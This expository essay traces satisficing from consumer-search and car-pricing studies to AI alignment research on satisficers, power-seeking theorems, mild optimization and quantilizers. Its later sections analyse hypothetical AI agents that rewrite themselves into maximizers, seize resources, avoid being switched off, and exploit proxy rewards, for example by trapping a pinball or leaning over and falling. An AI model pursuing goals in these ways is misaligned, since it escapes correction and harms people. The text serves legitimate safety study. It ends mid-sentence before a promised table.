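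Van Baal studied buyers who didn't know the prices. He starts with a woman who wants to pay at most €600 for a refrigerator. She finds it for €800 and raises her limit to €700. A second seller asks €1,000, and she raises her limit again, to €750. She then finds the refrigerator for €720, lowers her limit to €730, and eventually buys it for €720. In his model, the limit moves part of the way towards the lowest price the buyer has found so far. In this case, it moves up by half the gap and down by two thirds.

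Van Baal tested the model online with 428 members of a consumer panel, who each made eight simulated shopping trips. Visiting a seller cost €5 or €20 in play money. Before the first visit, and after each visit without a purchase, participants stated the most they would pay, under rules that made it best to answer honestly. They visited 2.3 sellers on average. Of the 3,344 purchases, 98.5 per cent were at the lowest price the buyer had seen, and in 9.7 per cent the buyer returned to a seller she had left earlier. Van Baal concludes that his model explains changes in the limits people set well.

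These buyers didn't know the distribution of prices, so their moving limits are weak evidence for satisficing. A maximizer who sees prices of €800 and €1,000 learns that refrigerators are more expensive than she thought, and may raise her limit too. As van Baal notes, economists have had models of such buyers since the 1970s. The returns to earlier sellers do count against the simplest model of maximizing, in which the buyer knows the distribution and keeps the same limit throughout, because she would buy from a seller on her first visit or not at all.

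A sharper test would vary a price that isn't the lowest. After seeing €800, van Baal's buyer should respond the same way to a second price of €900 or €1,000, because the lowest price is still €800. A buyer who is learning about the market could respond differently. The test would also need stronger incentives than van Baal's, which were a chance to win one of fifteen €20 vouchers.

### Car dealers and taxi drivers

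The best field evidence comes from used-car dealers. In *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025) combined online listings of used cars in Germany with interviews. They found that 97 per cent of 628 dealers used a rule much like the house seller's. The dealer starts with a high price, keeps it for a fixed time and then cuts it, usually by a set amount, until the car sells.

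Suppose a dealer lists a car at €12,000 and cuts the price by €400 every four weeks. If he gets an almost identical car four weeks later, he lists it at €12,000 beside the first, which now costs €11,600. Artinger and Gigerenzer call this the "cheap twin paradox". Their pricing rule predicts it, along with high starting prices and long periods without a price change. The standard equilibrium model of such a market predicts none of these, although it fits the average price and the spread of prices across the market.

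The twins are some evidence against the hypothesis that the dealer maximizes and learns from experience. If a car hasn't sold for four weeks at €12,000, such a dealer should revise his estimate of demand for its twin and price the second car accordingly. Storage costs don't easily explain the difference in price, since both cars take up the same space. But the cars may differ in ways that don't appear in the listings.

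Other results fit both theories. Dealers adjust the starting price, the waiting time and the size of the cut to local conditions, such as the number of competitors. In densely populated areas they wait less before cutting the price. A maximizer would too, because more buyers see the car each week and the dealer finds out sooner that it is too expensive. In *Heuristic Pricing in an Uncertain Market*, an earlier version of the study, Artinger and Gigerenzer also found "first evidence" that the rule can earn more than the equilibrium strategy. If so, a dealer who follows it may lose little or nothing by not maximizing.

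Taxi drivers offer a cleaner test because the two theories predict opposite behaviour. Colin Camerer and colleagues suggested in 1997 that drivers go home once they have earned a target for the day. A driver with a target of $200 works ten hours when she earns $20 an hour but only eight when she earns $25. A maximizer would work longer on the better-paid day, and search costs don't change this. Economists have disputed the evidence for daily targets ever since.

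### Learning with a satisfaction level

Animals also seem to act on a target. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) cites studies in which animals that expect to find less food than they need tend to prefer a variable source, while those that expect enough prefer a reliable one. For example, suppose one place always yields 10 grams and another yields 5 or 15 with equal chances. A bird that needs 12 grams to survive the night can get enough only at the second place, while a bird that needs 8 is sure to get enough at the first. But an animal that maximized its chance of survival would make the same choices, so these studies can't distinguish satisficing from maximizing.

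Risk-sensitive satisficing is a learning rule that works in this way. Researchers test it on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines without knowing how often each one pays. The rule gives each machine the score

share of all plays so far × (average pay-off so far − satisfaction level)

and always plays the machine with the highest score. Say machine A has had eight of the ten plays so far and B two, and both have paid half the time. At a satisfaction level of 0.6, A scores 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.08 and B scores −0.02, so the rule tries B, the one it knows less about. At a level of 0.4, A scores 0.08 and B scores 0.02, so the rule stays with A.

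The level therefore determines whether the player keeps exploring. Suppose one machine pays on 80 per cent of plays and another on 40 per cent:

| Satisfaction level | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | the player may settle on either machine, since both are satisfactory |
| 0.6 | the player settles on the better machine |
| 1.0 | the player never settles and makes a quarter of all plays on the worse machine |

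In the last case both machines fall short of the level on average, the better one by 0.2 and the worse one by 0.6. Under the rule, the player always picks the machine with the smaller total shortfall so far, and so plays the better one three times as often as the other. The player wins 70 per cent of the time, however long the game lasts, instead of the 80 per cent that playing only the better machine would give. Ashby's homeostat would have the same problem if none of its settings were stable.

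Shinriki and colleagues simulated 1,000 games with eight machines each. They used a maximizer's measure, regret, which is the total expected pay-off a player loses by not always playing the best machine. With the level fixed at 1.0, regret grew at a steady rate. Letting the player lower the level towards the best average seen so far, as evidence against the other machines built up, reduced regret. Simon expected people to lower their level in this way when their search fails.

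A well-chosen fixed level can work well. In *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits*, Ito, Takahashi and Kono (2025) combined the rule with a neural network for problems in which the best choice depends on circumstances. With a fixed level, their method had less regret than all the competing methods on two datasets. But they had picked the best-performing of several versions of their own method, which makes the comparison less fair.

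These simulations show what a satisficing rule would do and when it would differ from maximizing, but they can't show whether people use one. If the aspiration level lies between the pay-offs of the best and second-best machines, only the best machine is satisfactory, so a satisficer ends up playing it, just as a maximizer would. Shinriki and colleagues call a level in this range the optimal satisfaction level and used it in some of their simulations. They could set it because they knew how often each machine paid, which is what the player is trying to find out.

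## Why a satisficing machine may still be dangerous

In most of these experiments, a satisficer could at worst earn less than a maximizer. Alignment researchers worry about a different problem, a machine that is very good at pursuing an objective its designers got wrong. Suppose a stationery firm asks a powerful planning system to make as many paperclips as possible. A plan to take over every steelworks in the country scores higher than a plan to fill the warehouse, so a maximizer would choose the takeover. Researchers have examined whether asking for only ten paperclips would solve the problem, and found that a machine with such a modest target might still do a great deal of harm.

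### Three agents with one name

People often mean different things by a "satisficing machine". Suppose utility is the number of paperclips, and the aspiration level is nine. A threshold agent accepts any plan whose expected utility is at least nine. A probability maximizer chooses the plan with the best chance of producing at least nine paperclips. A capped maximizer assigns no value to paperclips after the ninth, and chooses the plan with the highest expected utility on that scale.

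| Plan | Expected paperclips | Chance of at least nine | Expected paperclips, counting at most nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine: ten paperclips, with a 5% risk of none | 9.5 | 95% | 8.55 |
| New machine: ten paperclips, with a 10% risk of only eight | 9.8 | 90% | 8.9 |
| Gamble: a one-in-a-million chance of a billion, otherwise none | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.000009 |

The probability maximizer uses the old machine and the capped maximizer uses the new one. An ordinary maximizer takes the gamble. The threshold agent may choose any of the three, because each has an expected utility above nine.

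Two of these agents are maximizers with unusual utility functions. If reaching the level is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, a plan that reaches it with probability p has an expected utility of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

so maximizing the probability is the same as maximizing this utility. The capped maximizer's utility for n paperclips is the smaller of n and 9. Both agents have to compare all the plans, and both prefer any improvement, however small.

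Only the threshold agent can stop at a plan that is good enough. It follows one of the milder rules that Simon dropped from his 1953 draft. Under the stricter rule he published, a chooser who needs nine paperclips would reject all three plans in the table, because each might produce fewer than nine.

### Doubt that never reaches zero

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even a seemingly self-limiting goal can lead a machine to use up enormous resources. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, applies the argument to an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. After the agent appears to have made them, it can still gain by becoming more certain that there are ten.

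Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure it has met its target, but it may have miscounted, or a sensor may be faulty. If each recount finds and corrects nine in ten of the remaining mistakes, the doubt falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, then to 0.01 per cent, but never to zero. Stopping gains the agent nothing, so another recount is always better. When recounts no longer help much, better instruments might, and so might more computers to look for errors nobody has thought of. A person would stop because she has other things to do, but this agent has no other use for its time or the world's resources.

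The argument applies to the probability maximizer and the capped maximizer, but the threshold agent doesn't have to continue. If it is 90 per cent sure of having ten paperclips, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it may stop if its threshold is nine. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave this example and preferred the threshold definition for this reason. But if the designer sets the threshold at ten and gives no credit for extra paperclips, the threshold agent can never stop either, because checking can't make it completely certain.

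The guide presents Bostrom's view alongside an objection by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thought that people who predict disaster wrongly assume that intelligence comes with a wish to dominate. Bostrom's agent has no such wish and takes resources only because they help it count paperclips.

### Becoming a maximizer

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that the threshold agent is no safer if it can change its own program. His argument runs as follows:

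1. A maximizer of U always makes the decision with the highest expected U, while a satisficer sometimes makes another.
2. So the expected value of U is at least as high if a maximizer is at work as if an otherwise equal satisficer is. (Armstrong excepted cases where others punish an agent for being a maximizer.)
3. If the satisficer has a plan that reaches its level, it can therefore also reach the level by turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the plan to that.
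4. If the plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, rewriting is the easier way.

He concluded that, without very well-designed rules against this, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

The word "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong for steps 1 to 3, which show only that becoming a maximizer is acceptable to the agent. Commenters pointed out that a satisficer whose expected utility is already high enough has no motive to change. Armstrong argued that a satisficer might not reach its aspiration level by staying as it is.

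A commenter called BruceyB supplied a case in which rewriting is the only acceptable plan. Sally, whose level is nine paperclips, takes part in a game show that begins with the toss of a coin. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she can refuse them and get ten. As a threshold agent she will accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect

0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5

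which is below her level. A maximizer would hold out for ten and could expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. Sally therefore rewrites herself before the toss.

She could avoid this by choosing a whole strategy in advance and sticking to it. Armstrong saw this as further support for his argument, because an agent that plans this way already behaves like a maximizer. But it does so here only because nine is the most anyone can expect from this game. If Sally's level were 8.5, she could take the nine paperclips and remain as she is. The pressure to maximize is strongest when the level is close to the best possible result.

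The capped maximizer has good reason not to become an ordinary maximizer, which would take the gamble in the table even though it is worth almost nothing on the capped scale. Armstrong's argument is therefore about the threshold agent, and a ban on self-modification would not fully answer it. An agent that can't edit its own program might build a separate maximizer to collect resources, which could keep collecting them after the agent had reached its level and stopped.

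Adding a requirement that expected utility must never fall below the level doesn't solve the problem. One reply to Armstrong's post noted that an agent could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off as soon as it reached the level. It would then receive no evidence that could lower its estimate.

### Which acceptable plan?

Armstrong returned to the subject in a March 2015 post on the online forum LessWrong. He now thought the real problem was that nobody had specified what a satisficer does. The rule does not require a satisficer to do only the minimum needed to reach its aspiration level, although people imagine that it will.

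In Armstrong's example, an agent needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could press the button and do nothing else. It could also turn itself into a maximizer of almost anything, or send out a machine to convert the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button. The satisficing rule permits all these plans because they all reach 0.5. Armstrong argued that designers who want the agent to leave the rest of the world alone have to build that in deliberately.

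A maximizer rarely has more than one acceptable plan to choose from, since two plans seldom have exactly the same expected utility. An agent that accepts any plan above a threshold usually has several, and the lower the threshold, the more it may choose from. Its safety then depends on how it chooses among them.

### The retargetability theorem

The simplest way to choose is at random. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved a result that covers agents that choose this way and many other kinds of agent. They use "power" to mean the ability to reach many different outcomes, which an agent usually loses when it dies or someone switches it off.

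Their example is the video game *Pac-Man*. If the player's character goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and each is a version of the same goal with the labels exchanged. The table compares a maximizer with a satisficer that picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3.

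| Utility of death | Number of versions | Maximizer | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | dies | survives half the time |
| 5 | 2 | survives | survives half the time |
| 0 | 2 | survives | always survives |

The maximizer survives in four of the six versions. The satisficer is more likely to survive than die in two versions and equally likely to do either in the other four. Averaged over all six, each agent survives two thirds of the time, because two of the three outcomes require survival and an outcome's name doesn't affect how either agent treats it.

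Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if changing a setting, such as the utility function, redirects its choices from one group of outcomes to another. Whenever the maximizer chooses death, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes it choose the apple. The theorem generalizes this example. If the larger group of outcomes contains n separate copies of the smaller one, then for any goal, at least n times as many of the versions made by swapping utilities between outcomes favour the larger group as favour the smaller.

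The result applies to any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. That includes agents that maximize expected utility, minimize it, choose better options more often without always choosing the best, or draw a few options at random and take the best of them. It also includes satisficers that choose at random among acceptable options, and lowering their aspiration level doesn't exempt them.

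Turner and Tadepalli write that two thirds of the versions favour survival under all four rules they tabulate. But in their figures for the satisficer, survival is more likely than death in one third of the versions, and the two are equally likely in the rest. The theorem still holds, because no version makes death more likely than survival.

The effect grows with the number of outcomes. If staying active leaves 500 outcomes open and shutting down leads to one, a satisficer that accepts the two best outcomes will shut down once in 501 times, on average over all versions. No version will be more likely to shut down than to stay active.

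### What "most goals" leaves out

"Most" in this theorem refers to versions of a goal with the labels exchanged, not to the goals people are likely to give a machine. A company that builds a system to schedule meetings doesn't choose its objective at random from all the possible ways of scoring futures. So even if 99 per cent of the versions favour staying active, the system doesn't necessarily have a 99 per cent chance of resisting shutdown.

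Power in this technical sense is also not always harmful. When Pac-Man avoids a ghost, for example, he takes nothing from anyone. To show that a machine is dangerous, one must also show that the outcomes that require power include seizing it from people, and that the machine could bring them about. Turner and Tadepalli say their results do not prove that anyone will build such agents. They list cases where the results are no cause for concern, including systems that share human interests and systems whose decisions are not retargetable. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, argues that such theorems fail to support the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence.

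The satisficer in the proof is also very capable. It picks a final outcome at random and then brings it about, which takes more skill than acting at random. A driver who picks a random town and drives there will get much farther than one who turns the wheel at random. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, most of the screens reachable after 1,000 steps lie outside the first room, so an agent that picks one of them at random will usually have to leave. DQN, an early deep-learning method for playing video games, never learned to leave the room under any reward the researchers considered. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable because they find more of the available outcomes. If they are right, the theorem has little bearing on weak systems and becomes more relevant as systems improve.

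### Effort, easy plans and harmless defaults

One reply is to limit the agent's effort. In the recounting example, the first three recounts raise the probability of success by 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009 percentage points. If each recount carries a penalty equivalent to 0.05 points, the agent stops after two. *Superintelligence 12* similarly notes that short time horizons and goals that need few resources give an agent less reason to invest in infrastructure, and commenters there proposed fixed limits on energy, computing time and space.

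Such limits help only if they count the right things. If buying ten paperclips takes five units of effort and stealing them takes one, a penalty on effort favours theft. Armstrong's agent also saves effort by rewriting itself, unless the limit covers everything its successor does. In one of his 2015 posts, *Defining a limited satisficer*, Armstrong suggested that the AI could build a measure of optimization power that doesn't depend on any particular goal, and keep its own score low. To test for dangerous indifference, he suggested giving the AI imaginary destructive powers that take no effort to use and seeing whether it would use them.

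Designers could also let the agent take the first acceptable plan it finds, as Simon's chooser does. Most searches for a way to get ten paperclips would find "buy a box" long before "take over a steelworks". A commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post argued that the agent would also have reason to prefer a modest plan, because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition and might fail, while people would probably grant a small request.

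This reply is strong for goals that ordinary plans can reach, but weaker when the aspiration level is high, such as finding a cure for a disease that no laboratory has been able to cure. The easy plans then fail, and the agent moves on to unusual ones. Which plans are easy also depends on the agent. A system that is very good at breaking into computers might find a way to steal something before it finds a way to buy it from the shop.

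A third possibility is to give the agent a harmless default, such as doing nothing, which it chooses whenever that is acceptable. Suppose that death in the *Pac-Man* example stands for switching off, and that the satisficer switches off whenever this is worth at least 3. It then switches off in four of the six versions. The theorem no longer applies, because the choice depends on what an option is as well as on its utility. A maximizer with the same default would switch off in only two versions, since it can use the default only to break ties. Designers can therefore add a safeguard by using the freedom that Armstrong saw as a gap in the satisficer's definition.

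A harmless default is hard to identify. Doing nothing, for example, is a poor choice for a machine that is steering a car. If the default falls short of the aspiration level, the agent has to act, and the designers need some way to limit what it changes. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) looked for a general definition of low impact that would keep a powerful AI from changing the world extensively even if its goal was dangerous. One commenter on Bostrom's argument thought it was simple to tell a machine to make ten paperclips, then do nothing and let the world go on as usual. He reasoned that a machine unable to understand the last part could not be trusted to understand "ten paperclips" either. But people can check a count of ten fairly easily, whereas someone has to decide which changes are "usual", because every action changes the world in some way.

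Other designs choose at random from a distribution of actions that people already trust, or apply safety criteria to the acceptable plans.

### Simon's procedure and its translation

Several of these objections depend on treating satisficing as a rule about expected utility. Bostrom's argument applies only to an agent that gains from every increase in certainty, but Simon's chooser stops as soon as it judges an alternative sure to be satisfactory. His rule would fail only if "all possible outcomes" included every conceivable error of counting or memory, because the chooser could then never accept anything.

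The complaint that a satisficer's choice is undefined applies to the threshold agent but not to Simon's procedure, which takes the first satisfactory alternative it finds. Which one it takes depends on the order in which it finds them, and so does whether the retargetability theorem applies. If that order is unrelated to what the alternatives are, taking the first satisfactory one is the same as picking a satisfactory one at random, so the theorem applies. The proof does not cover a search that starts with familiar, local actions.

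A weaker form of Armstrong's 2011 argument applies to Simon's procedure. The procedure doesn't favour becoming a maximizer, but a machine following it could become one if that were the first satisfactory plan it found.

A badly chosen standard is a problem for Simon's procedure and all three agents. If the standard covers only paperclips, a plan that makes ten of them and poisons a river is satisfactory. Simon's procedure uses separate aspiration levels, so a designer can add one for the river. A commenter on Armstrong's post thought that with hundreds of such levels, it would be hard for a machine to neglect anything people care about. Armstrong replied that the levels reduce to one, because the agent can score each plan by its margin on the level where it does worst. This single score keeps all the requirements, but like the original list, it protects only what somebody thought to include.

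Simon's chooser also lowers its aspirations when the search keeps failing, which none of the three agents does. If ten paperclips turn out very hard to get, the chooser may settle for eight, while an agent with a fixed level of nine has to look for more drastic plans.

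## Limiting a maximizer: mild optimization and quantilizers

Alignment researchers use the term mild optimization for any design meant to make an AI system pursue a goal without pursuing it to the extreme. *Mild optimization*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, gives the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, rather than painting every car it can reach or using up resources to become slightly more certain that the first car is pink.

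Taylor et al. (2016) included mild optimization among eight problems in a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. They wanted formal models of systems that "try as hard as necessary but no harder". Many systems at the time were mild only because they were weak, and this protection would fade as they improved. Engineers also limited optimization in practical ways, for example by restricting how far ahead a chess program searches so that people can enjoy playing against it. But nobody knew how to measure in general how hard a system was optimizing, so designers couldn't simply penalize excessive optimization.

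Mild optimization differs from low impact, because an AI penalized for its impact might still try as hard as possible to reduce it. Taylor et al. imagined such a system using every resource it had to keep bystanders from noticing it. Arbital's entry recommends combining the two properties, because a mild optimizer is less likely to find the flaws in an imperfect measure of impact.

### Goodhart's law

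Designers usually give a machine a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it is optimized hard. In a short definition on LessWrong, plex and TurnTrout (2020) describe mild optimization as a way to mitigate this effect.

Suppose a program writes summaries whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A scoring model rates them correctly, except for the one in 1,000 that is worthless gibberish, which it scores at 100. The program writes n summaries and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling.

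| Summaries written | Average score of the one kept | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 30 | 12.3 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 18.5 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 66.9 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Selecting from more summaries helps up to about 30. Beyond that, quality falls while the score keeps rising, so a designer who watches only the score would think the summaries were still improving.

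### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a way to limit this kind of selection. According to MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's summary of her work, she offered it as a formal version of satisficing. A q-quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by expected utility. The base distribution is a reference spread of actions, for example those a person might take. The procedure is:

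1. List the actions in the base distribution from the highest expected utility to the lowest.
2. Go down the list, adding up the base probabilities, until they reach q. If the last action takes the total above q, count only the part of its probability that fits.
3. Draw one of these actions at random, in proportion to the probabilities counted.

Suppose the stationery firm has records of how its office managers responded when it asked them for as many paperclips as possible. The table shows roughly how often each agent would choose each plan, in rounded figures.

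| Plan, best first | Managers | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over a steelworks | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 100% |
| Negotiate a bulk contract | 4% | 40% | 99.99% | – |
| Order from the usual supplier | 16% | 60% | – | – |
| Buy some at the corner shop | 50% | – | – | – |
| Forget about it | 30% | – | – | – |

The quantilizer imitates the managers when q is 1 and always takes over a steelworks when q is one in a million or less. At values in between, it chooses better plans than a typical manager and rarely does anything that managers almost never do.

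### The bound on expected cost

Let P(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Step 3 divides the counted probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ P(a) / q

Now suppose each action has a hidden cost C(a), which the utility function leaves out and which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by C(a) and adding up over all actions gives

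Σ Q(a) × C(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a) × C(a)

so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If a disaster has a base probability of one in a million, its probability stays at or below one in ten thousand when q is 0.01. This holds for disasters that nobody thought of, because the proof doesn't use any information about which actions are costly.

The guarantee applies to a single choice. A firm that ran 10,000 such quantilizers could have a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster, compared with 1 per cent for 10,000 managers.

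Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same protection achieves higher expected utility. If a strategy makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, an adversary could attach all the hidden cost to that action and push the strategy's expected cost above the bound. A strategy that is safe against every possible cost function must therefore keep every action within the 1/q limit. The q-quantilizer gets the most expected utility within that limit by giving the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1.

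The theorem makes three assumptions: the hidden part of the objective contains only costs, the base distribution's expected cost is low, and the designer wants protection against the worst possible cost function. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the guarantee as

performance ≥ expected utility − k/q

where k is the most that the base distribution loses on average through hidden costs. If the utility of the base actions is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the guarantee looks like this:

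| q | Expected utility | Guaranteed if k = 0.5 | Guaranteed if k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 49.5 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 74 | 65 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 90 | 45 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 49.5 | −400.5 |

The best q depends on k, which the designer usually doesn't know. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they act in, warns that turning up such a setting seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. The table shows why, since the measured utility in the second column only rises as q falls.

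Carey also dropped the assumption that hidden effects are never beneficial. Suppose half the human plans include a safety check that saves $1,000, and the other half, which are faster, cause $1,000 of damage. The hidden effects average zero, so k is zero. But a utility function that rewards speed could lead the quantilizer to choose only the damaging plans. Carey proved that if hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee. If hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either imitation or full optimization has the best guarantee.

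### Where a safe base distribution comes from

Taylor et al. thought the main problem was finding a distribution in which a random action is safe and a random action from the top 1 per cent is likely to solve the task. If the distribution is random electrical signals to a robot's motors, nearly all of them make it twitch on the floor, so a designer would need an extremely small q to get it to fetch a cup of coffee. If the distribution comes from people who operate the robot by remote control and succeed half the time, q can be 0.5 or a little less.

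Human behaviour is a poorer base for tasks that people can't do. Suppose one research plan in a million would lead to a cure for some disease, and one in a million would cause an epidemic. To find the cure reliably, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million, but with q that small, the probability of an epidemic could rise to 1 without breaking the bound. Quantilization therefore works best when good solutions are uncommon among human actions but disasters are far rarer.

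A defender could answer that an epidemic would often score badly on the stated goal too, so the quantilizer would exclude it. The bound describes the worst case, in which the harmful plans also rank highest. MIRI's summary gives an example of this, where an AI lowers cancer rates by giving people another fatal illness. If this plan has a low probability under the base distribution, the quantilizer is unlikely to choose it even though it scores well.

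The designer must also learn the distribution from a limited number of examples. If people cause a disaster once in a million attempts, but a model trained to imitate them does so once in 10,000, the bound at q = 0.01 is one in 100. The designer could not detect the difference from records of a few thousand attempts.

Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers also do badly when typical actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Many decisions in government or medicine carry large risks whatever anyone chooses, and a tenfold increase in an already large expected harm is hard to accept.

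### Ten choices instead of one

The bound weakens quickly when a quantilizer makes a series of choices. Suppose a theft takes ten steps, such as copying a password or opening a certain file, and an employee has a one-in-20 chance of taking each step for innocent reasons. If the steps are independent, the chance that she takes all ten is about one in ten trillion. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately at q = 0.1 can be ten times as likely as she is to take each one, a 50 per cent chance. Its chance of taking all ten is then about one in 1,000, which is higher than hers by a factor of 10¹⁰.

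The designer can avoid this by quantilizing only once, over complete ten-step plans. With q at 0.1, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it is among human plans. But this also limits the results to those of the best tenth of human plans, whereas ten separate choices can combine ten unusually good steps.

Separate choices are safe enough if the hidden costs add up. If each step costs $1 on average in the base distribution, whatever the other steps are, ten steps cost $10 on average, and the quantilizer's expected cost is at most $100. The factor of 10¹⁰ applies to harm that only a particular combination of steps causes. Vanessa Kosoy studied the additive case in an April 2018 post, listed in LessWrong's *mild optimization* index. She replaced the general hidden cost with an unknown penalty in the reward for each step, and found that the resulting policy shares several properties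 with ordinary optimal policies.

### A maximizer with a few bits

Another objection is that a quantilizer is hardly different from a maximizer with a very short output. If plans are drawn at random from the base distribution and numbered, about one in 1,024 belongs to the top 1,024th. The first such plan therefore usually has a number around 1,000, which takes about ten bits to write down. A maximizer that could only output a ten-bit number to pick a plan from this list would do roughly as well as a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024. In general, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of 1/q, or about 6.6 bits when q is 0.01. Critics consider this damning because alignment researchers had already concluded that narrow communication channels would not make a powerful maximizer safe.

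The argument is roughly correct, but it restates the cost bound rather than refuting it. The effect of a ten-bit message depends on the plans it selects from. If each plan on a list of 1,024 has a one-in-a-million chance of being disastrous, the list has only about a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a disaster. But a list of arbitrary computer programs may well include one that builds a maximizer. The comparison also helps keep count of selection over time, since ten choices at q = 0.1 amount to about 33 bits.

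### Building a maximizer

A plain satisficer may accept turning itself into a maximizer. According to MIRI's summary, a quantilizer can avoid this because building a maximizer is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If a person has a one-in-a-billion chance of building one, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so.

*Embedded Agency* is less hopeful, arguing that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds other agents. Either position can be right, depending on the base distribution. If that distribution is based on what AI engineers do, building a powerful optimizer is an ordinary action. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 samples from the top 1% of the distribution. If one engineer in 200 would build a powerful optimizer and this ranks above every other plan, the quantilizer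 will build one half the time.

The base distribution also determines whether the retargetability theorem applies. Turner and Tadepalli included quantilizers in their proof, but with a base distribution that gives every option the same probability. In their *Pac-Man* example, death stands for switching off. Suppose the base distribution instead gives death 90 per cent and the cherry and the apple 5 per cent each. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 can at most double the 10 per cent chance of survival, so it switches off at least 80 per cent of the time in all six versions of the goal. A maximizer switches off in only two of them.

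### Tests in three games

Carey tested quantilizers on games in which he changed the reward so that the agent's proxy differed from what the designer wanted. People supplied the demonstrations.

| Game | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | What the designer wanted | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | distance to the right | reach the finish quickly | stayed on the right-hand hill |
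| Hopper | 3,835 | average forward lean | stay upright and move forward | leaned over and fell |
| Video Pinball | 380 | game score | score without trapping the ball | trapped the ball between two bumpers |

For each quantilizer, he ranked the demonstrations by the proxy and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction. He compared the quantilizers with imitation of all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent, which learned by trial and error to maximize the proxy.

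The quantilizers did better than the optimizer in all three games, but only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, so Carey overstates the results by writing in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks". Quantilization also did best in Hopper, not in Video Pinball as the theory predicted. Video Pinball was the only game with a guarantee, because its hidden effects could only be harmful.

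Carey points out that his quantilizers had only samples from the base distribution and that the networks only approximated the right behaviour. The number of examples may also have mattered, since the top 1 per cent is about 38 demonstrations in Hopper but only four in Video Pinball. Quantilization discards most of its data, which is a drawback when people have to supply it.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent that needs no human examples. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. Suppose 101 states pass the threshold. 100 of them are good, and one is bad but shows the highest reward because of a faulty sensor. A maximizer settles in the bad state, but this agent has only a one-in-101 chance of settling there. Its average loss gets close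 to zero when corrupt states are a small enough share of all states. But the agent must first visit every state, including any dangerous ones.

### Best-of-n and penalties for leaving a reference model

Best-of-n sampling satisfies the same bound as a quantilizer. An output can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-10 therefore offers the same protection as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, though by Taylor's theorem on quantilizers it can't have a higher expected score. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, best-of-10 averages 9.1 and the quantilizer averages 9.5. But best-of-10 takes less computation, because it needs only 10 draws, while one way to approximate the quantilizer is to draw 100 outputs and pick one of the best ten at random.

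Developers of language models have more often limited optimization with a penalty. They train a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer, then adjust the language model to get a high reward r without moving far from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. They maximize

average reward − β × divergence from the reference model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. The best solution gives each output a probability proportional to

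P(a) × e^(r(a)/β)

A quantilizer depends only on how outputs rank, while this formula also depends on how large the reward is. Suppose the reward model in the summary example gives the gibberish a score of 1,000 instead of 100. The table shows how often each method would then produce it.

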